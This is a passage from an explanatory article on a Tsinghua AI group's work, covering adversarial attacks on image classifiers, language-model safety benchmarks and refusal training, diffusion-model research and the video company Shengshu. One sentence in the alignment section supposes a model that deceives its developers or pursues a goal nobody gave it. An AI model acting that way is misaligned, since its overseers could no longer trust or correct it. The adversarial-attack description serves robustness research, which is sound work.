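Zhang Bo drew a broader conclusion from this fragility, which he set out with Zhu and their colleague Su Hang in a Chinese-language paper from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI. The paper appeared online on 22 September 2020. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023) is the English version.

In their scheme, first-generation AI reasons with knowledge that people have written down. It is easy to understand but handles uncertainty and unforeseen situations poorly. Second-generation AI, mainly deep learning, learns from data. It performs far better at tasks such as recognising images and speech, but it is fragile and opaque. The third generation would use both knowledge and data.

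Their main example of fragility is the group's own momentum attack. Inception v3 recognised a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 per cent confidence. After ten steps of the attack, the photograph looked the same to people, but the network labelled it a dog with 99.99 per cent confidence. The three blame incomplete and noisy training data, and also what networks learn from it. In one network trained to recognise objects, a unit that helped to identify birds responded to a small patch of the head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses could activate the same unit, and the network then classified them as birds. People recognise a bird from meaningful parts, and the three want machines to do the same.

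They propose two routes and recommend following both. The first connects a symbolic layer to a perceptual layer, with knowledge guiding the step from raw features to meaningful parts. The second keeps everything in the vectors that neural networks use and improves deep learning by adding knowledge, for example through the group's RegBayes method. They admit that the first route depends on how the brain works, which nobody understands well, and that nobody knows how far the second can go.

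The robustness results show that networks are fragile, but they give much less support to the proposed remedy of adding knowledge. Neither of the 2020 paper's two example defences, the denoiser and ADP, uses knowledge of what a bird or a dog is. Adversarial training, which did best in the group's own benchmark, is entirely data-driven because it only adds harder data. A fair test would take two similar classifiers, give one of them knowledge about the parts of objects, and let an attacker who understood both try to fool them. Neither the competition nor the benchmark did this.

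Opacity and fragility are also less closely connected than the argument suggests. The linear classifier described earlier is easy to fool, even though anyone can read all 1,000 of its weights. Understanding a model may help people repair it, but it doesn't make the model robust.

The Chinese paper mentions the denoiser's victory in 2017 and another at an invitational contest in Las Vegas in 2018, but not the attack that reduced its accuracy to zero. It does say in general terms that later attacks soon broke many defences, and gives this as another reason to pursue the third generation. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* cites a 2020 paper on attacks adapted to particular defences that the Chinese paper does not cite.

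### RealAI and language models

RealAI, the Beijing company that Zhu co-founded in 2018, also used the group's robustness research. Preqin's *RealAI*, a profile in an investment database, names Tsinghua's AI institute as the initiator. It lists four rounds of financing and a focus on industry and finance. Tian Tian, a former doctoral student of Zhu's, was RealAI's chief executive. The company sold RealSafe, a platform for testing and strengthening AI models, and software for detecting faked images and videos. It stayed close to the laboratory, and Xiao Zihao, one of the benchmark's seven authors, worked at RealAI. RealAI later helped found Shengshu, the company behind Vidu.

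The group extended its broad testing to models that handle both images and text. In 2024 Zhang Yichi, Dong, Zhu and colleagues published MultiTrust, a benchmark that tested 21 such models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. In these tests, even an irrelevant image could make a model more likely to disclose private information or show bias, so safety training for text alone is not enough for models that accept images.

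Two projects from 2025 tried to improve language models themselves. STAIR trains a model to reason step by step about whether a request is dangerous before answering it, and searches possible lines of reasoning for good training examples. RealSafe-R1 applied a related idea to smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers, including Dong, used about 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a suitable refusal, aiming to make the models safer without weakening them at other tasks. Both methods rely on the model's own reasoning, which is closer to what Zhang Bo asked for than the denoiser was.

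This work covers only part of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It deals mainly with misuse and manipulation, such as a user seeking dangerous instructions or an attacker altering an image. A model could resist both and still deceive its developers or pursue a goal nobody gave it. But the two problems overlap. Kurakin and colleagues, including the TSAIL team, called robustness an important part of AI safety because attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful systems.

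### Zhang on governance

Zhang Bo has never wanted AI to slow down, despite his interest in safety. In an interview around the 2020 World AI Conference, he told 看看新闻Knews that deep learning was unsafe and easy to deceive. He called for more research, which he thought was so difficult that the whole world should do it together.

When Zhang Bo spoke at his old school in September 2026, a pupil asked how to balance governance with innovation. Zhang replied that China must give priority to development, because the world would be hard to govern if China did not master AI, and governing AI would be possible only if it did. A subheading in Zhang Liqing's report of the visit calls governance the "safety floor", but the phrase does not appear in the remarks the report attributes to Zhang Bo.

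The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a country without the technology would have little influence over the rules for it. But it doesn't settle what to do when a system is both useful and unsafe, as Zhang had described deep learning six years earlier.

At the school he also described large language models as a combination of knowledge and data, not just big data. This brings them close to his third generation of AI, although they acquire most of their knowledge by training on text. Attackers can still manipulate them, so if they count as third-generation AI, combining knowledge with data has not been enough to make AI robust.

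## Diffusion models, Vidu and the move into video generation

The group's robustness research dealt with image classifiers. In 2022 the group began publishing papers on diffusion models, which generate images, and in 2023 Zhu founded a company that uses them to make videos.

### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a picture, picks a noise level and mixes in random noise:

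noisy picture = a × original + b × noise

Each noise level has its own fixed a and b, with a² + b² = 1. At the lowest level a is close to 1 and the picture looks untouched, while at the highest a is close to 0 and only noise is left. The network takes the noisy picture and the level and predicts the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it can check the prediction without human labels.

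Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18. A network that predicted the noise exactly would recover the original value, since (0.18 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.6.

But many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, and the network's best prediction is an average over all of them, so removing all the predicted noise at once from a very noisy picture would leave a blur. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards in small steps. At each step it runs the network, removes some of the predicted noise, and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The predictions become sharper as the picture becomes clearer.

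Standard diffusion models took 1,000 steps or more to generate a sample, and each step required a full run of a large network, while a GAN needed only one run. In *Analytic-DPM*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) estimated that diffusion models were roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than GANs.

### Fewer steps

*Analytic-DPM* is about the fresh noise. Each backward step draws from a normal distribution. The network determines its mean, but most researchers had set its variance by hand. Bao, Li, Zhu and Zhang Bo proved that the trained network already determines the best variance, meaning the one that brings the model closest to the true backward process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In terms of the predicted noise, their formula is

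best variance = λ² + c × (1 − average squared predicted noise)

where the average is per pixel, and λ² and c depend only on the noise levels at the two ends of the step. The noise that the program adds has an average square of 1. The network's predictions are averages over many possibilities, so they come out smaller. If their average square is 0.9, the missing 0.1 is noise that nobody could have predicted from the noisy picture, and the step has to allow for it. Longer steps have a larger c, so a bad choice of variance does more damage when there are few of them.

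The method needs no retraining. It can estimate the average from as few as 10 to 100 noisy pictures per noise level, and the calculation is done only once for each model. Bao and colleagues also proved upper and lower limits for the best variance, and they clipped estimates to that range because a real network is imperfect.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 as Fréchet inception distances (FID), which measure how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. DDIM is an earlier fast sampler that adds no fresh noise.

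| Sampler | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller hand-set variance | 44.45 | 15.21 | 10.94 | 5.11 |
| Standard, larger hand-set variance | 233.41 | 66.28 | 31.36 | 3.04 |
| Standard, calculated variance | 34.26 | 7.25 | 5.40 | 4.03 |
| DDIM | 21.31 | 7.74 | 6.08 | 4.13 |
| DDIM, calculated variance | 14.00 | 4.04 | 3.55 | 3.74 |

With the calculated variance, DDIM does about as well in 50 steps as it otherwise does in 1,000. Bao and colleagues reported speed-ups of 20 to 80 times across their data sets. Over the full 1,000 steps, however, the larger hand-set variance gave better pictures by FID, because the theorem concerns probabilities, which FID does not measure. On photographs of bedrooms, the method needed 100 steps to reach an FID of about 6, while a rival method that used a trained network to predict the variance needed 90.

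The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations. Like the group's older Bayesian work, it fits a simple distribution to a complicated one by minimising a divergence.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *DPM-Solver*, went further five months later. They started from a known version of the backward process that adds no fresh noise at all. The picture x then follows a smooth path from noise to image, and a differential equation describes its motion:

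rate of change of x = f(t) × x + k(t) × predicted noise

The noise schedule fixes f and k, so only the predicted noise requires the network. General-purpose solvers approximate the whole right-hand side, which introduces avoidable error because the f(t) × x part has an exact solution. For example, if x starts at 1 and its rate of change is −x, one straight-line step of length 1 gives 0, but the true answer is about 0.37.

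Lu and colleagues solved that part exactly, which left only an integral of the predicted noise over each step. The simplest approximation treats the prediction as constant during the step. This is equivalent to DDIM, which explains why DDIM had done better than the textbook method it resembles. The more accurate versions of DPM-Solver run the network at one or two extra points within the step to track how the prediction changes. Halving the step size then cuts the error to roughly a quarter or an eighth, compared with a half for DDIM.

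On CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver reached an FID of 4.70 with 10 runs of the network and 2.87 with 20. Its advantage over a general-purpose solver of the same order was largest with few runs. At 12 runs, the third-order version of DPM-Solver scored 6.03 and the general solver 48.75. When the general solver used DPM-Solver's way of measuring time, it still scored only 34.29 at 12 runs, but at 48 runs it nearly matched DPM-Solver, with 2.69 against 2.65. Lu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4 to 16 times over earlier samplers that needed no extra training, but acknowledged that diffusion models were still too slow for real-time use.

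### U-ViT and DiT

Neither sampler changed the network itself, which in 2022 was nearly always a U-Net. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image layer by layer and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the early layers to the late ones.

*All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie et al., 2022) replaced the U-Net, the convolutional network used in most diffusion models, with a transformer called U-ViT. Transformers process a sequence of tokens, which in language models are pieces of words, and every layer can relate any token to any other. U-ViT cuts the noisy image into small patches and treats each patch as a token, along with the noise level and the condition, such as a class label or caption. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, an existing encoder first compresses the image to a 32 by 32 grid. Patches of 2 by 2 then give 256 tokens, and the noise level and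 class label bring the total to 258.

U-ViT drops the shrinking and enlarging but keeps the shortcuts, which experiments showed mattered a great deal. The best way to join them was to place the early layer's output beside the late one's and let the network learn how to mix the two. Simply adding the outputs together did not help, because a transformer already does such additions internally.

In a test on captioned photographs, U-ViT achieved a better FID than a U-Net of similar size (5.95 against 7.32). Given a caption about a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball, the U-Net drew neither bat nor ball. The small U-ViT drew the ball, and a deeper one drew both. Bao and colleagues suspected that this was because words and image interact in every layer of U-ViT but only in some layers of a U-Net. U-ViT also worked well with the group's own sampler, DPM-Solver, reaching an FID of 3.18 in 10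 steps on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

Zhu's page at Tsinghua University calls U-ViT "the first diffusion transformer architecture with strong scalability". The obvious rival is DiT, the diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie (2022) introduced in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. The U-ViT preprint appeared in September 2022, three months before DiT's. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the two have nearly equal FID scores (lower is better), with 2.27 for DiT and 2.29 for U-ViT, although the U-ViT figure comes from a March 2023 revision. At 512 by 512, U-ViT scored 4.05, slightly behind the best earlier diffusion model at 3.85, while DiT beat all earlier diffusion models.

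The claim about U-ViT's scalability is weaker. Bao and colleagues found that going from 131 million to 287 million parameters improved the FID on small ImageNet images from 5.85 to 4.26. But their study of model size, which used CIFAR-10 and short training runs, found no gain beyond 13 layers or a width of 512. DiT provided better evidence that such models were worth enlarging, because Peebles and Xie made scaling their main subject and found that more computation per image consistently gave a better FID. Still, U-ViT was probably the first transformer to match a good U-Net at image generation, since GenViT, an earlier and smaller attempt, had an FID of 20.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.11 for U-ViT.

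DiT also got more of the credit. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) attributes the diffusion transformer to Peebles and Xie and lists OpenAI's video generator Sora and the Stable Diffusion 3 image models among the systems based on it.

### UniDiffuser

A transformer that takes everything as tokens can handle more than pictures. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*, trained one on pairs of pictures and captions and called it UniDiffuser. They added noise to the picture and the caption separately, each at its own randomly chosen level, and the network had to predict both lots of noise. The user of the finished model selects a task by choosing the two levels:

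| Noise in the picture | Noise in the text | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Falls step by step | None | Draw a picture for a given text |
| None | Falls step by step | Write a caption for a given picture |
| Falls step by step | Maximum throughout | Draw any picture |
| Falls step by step | Falls at the same rate | Produce a picture and a matching caption |

Text at maximum noise contains no information, so it in effect has no influence on the model's prediction. This also simplifies guidance, a common way of making pictures follow their captions more closely. Guidance compares a prediction made with the caption to one made without it, and exaggerates the difference. UniDiffuser makes the second prediction by setting the text noise to its maximum, without the special blank caption that other models need.

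Bao and colleagues found UniDiffuser better than earlier general-purpose models and comparable to Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 at generating images from text. UniDiffuser used important parts from other laboratories, including Stable Diffusion's image encoder and OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned the results back into words. The paper is the first of the four to list Zhu's new company, ShengShu, as an affiliation. Six of its ten authors, including Zhu and Bao, listed the company alongside a university.

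### When the group changed direction

The group's publication list at Tsinghua University shows when its research focus changed. The table below counts each paper once, classified by title alone. A paper counts as Bayesian if its title mentions Bayesian methods, a sampling or variational technique used for them, or a latent variable model such as a topic model. It counts as robustness if the title mentions adversarial attacks, examples or training, or a model's robustness, and as diffusion if the title mentions diffusion models or the stochastic differential equations behind them.

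| Theme | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Diffusion | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 3 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Total | 8 | 29 | 34 | 21 |

The 2023 list stops before that year's NeurIPS conference in December, so 2022 is the last full year.

Diffusion papers first appeared on the list in 2022 and made up about a quarter of it by 2023. The preparation began a little earlier, in 2021, when Bao, Zhu, Zhang and others published a paper on estimating the score function, which is another form of the noise that diffusion models predict. Bayesian titles had already fallen from most of the list in 2012 to about a fifth in 2018. But counting titles exaggerates the change, because *Analytic-DPM* is classed as a diffusion paper even though its mathematics would have suited the group ten years earlier.

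The largest category of papers from 2018 onwards is "other", so diffusion did not come to dominate either. "Other" includes object detection, reinforcement learning and, in 2023 alone, four papers on applying neural networks to the equations of physics.

### Shengshu and Vidu

Zhu founded Shengshu in March 2023, the month the UniDiffuser preprint appeared. RealAI, Ant Group and Baidu's venture arm incubated the company, as 钟 (2026) reports in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*. Zhu is its chief scientist. Its chief technology officer is Bao Fan, Zhu's former doctoral student and the lead author of three of the four papers above. Luo Yihang, who had worked on AI products at ByteDance's cloud division, has run the business as chief executive since around March 2025.

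The company's main product is Vidu, which makes videos from text or pictures. According to Zhu's page, Vidu launched on 27 April 2024, two months after Sora, and was the first "Sora-like" generator. Shengshu presented it at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing and opened it to users worldwide that July. Shengshu heavily promotes a feature that lets users upload pictures of people, objects and settings, which Vidu then tries to keep consistent throughout the video. Vidu Q3 came out in January 2026 and, according to 钟, ranked second on release on a video leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

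In July 2026 Zhu introduced Vidu S1, which generates video during a live conversation. A user can start from a picture of a person, cartoon character or pet and direct it by voice for as long as they like. The video has a resolution of 960 by 540 pixels and usually runs at 25 frames a second, with a maximum of 42, according to 智通财经 (2026) in *传AI视频平台生数科技考虑香港上市*. Four years earlier, the DPM-Solver paper had described diffusion models as too slow for this sort of use. It is unclear whether the group's samplers contributed to the improvement.

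Shengshu has also moved into robotics. It now describes itself as a developer of world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. In December 2025 it released Motus, a model for controlling robots, jointly with Tsinghua. Motus handles language, video and actions together and builds on UniDiffuser, according to 刘 (2026), in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*. UniDiffuser is a plausible basis for such a model because, if video and actions each have their own noise level, the same network can in principle predict what an action will do or find an action that leads to a desired scene. In April 2026 Shengshu released Motubrain, which it promotes as a general-purpose brain for robots with different bodies and for tasks with many steps. These are the company's descriptions, and success rates on unfamiliar tasks would be better evidence.

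The laboratory's work is hard to separate from the company's. *Analytic-DPM*, *DPM-Solver* and the U-ViT paper list only universities and public research institutes as affiliations, and the researchers released the code. UniDiffuser and Motus were joint efforts between the laboratory and the company. Vidu and Motubrain are Shengshu's products, although Zhu writes "We developed Vidu" on his university page, among the group's open-source releases. The published U-ViT was a model for still images, so its scores are weak evidence of Vidu's quality. Making long, consistent videos took further work and far more money than a university group usually has.

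Shengshu raised most of that money in 2026:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A+ | Over 600 million yuan | Xinglian Capital |
| April | B | Nearly 2 billion yuan | Alibaba Cloud |
| July | B+ | 500 million dollars (about 3.4 billion yuan) | Not reported |

The total is close to 6 billion yuan, and the April round valued the company at more than 2 billion dollars. For comparison, the five-year budget of the Tsinghua-Bosch centre was 50 million yuan.

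In March 2026, Shengshu became a joint-stock company, a usual step before a listing. In August, Bloomberg reported that Shengshu was considering a Hong Kong share sale to raise more than 500 million dollars, possibly in 2027, with the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities. Shengshu and both banks declined to comment, according to 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股*.

The market was crowded by then. 中財网's *阿里巴巴支持AI视频平台生数科技拟香港IPO* (2026) names ByteDance, Kuaishou and PixVerse as Shengshu's competitors for the customers OpenAI left behind when it suspended Sora. PixVerse was also reportedly planning a Hong Kong listing, perhaps before the end of 2026. Kuaishou's video business, Kling, had raised 2.8 billion dollars, more than three times what Shengshu raised that year, and Alibaba had invested in both companies.
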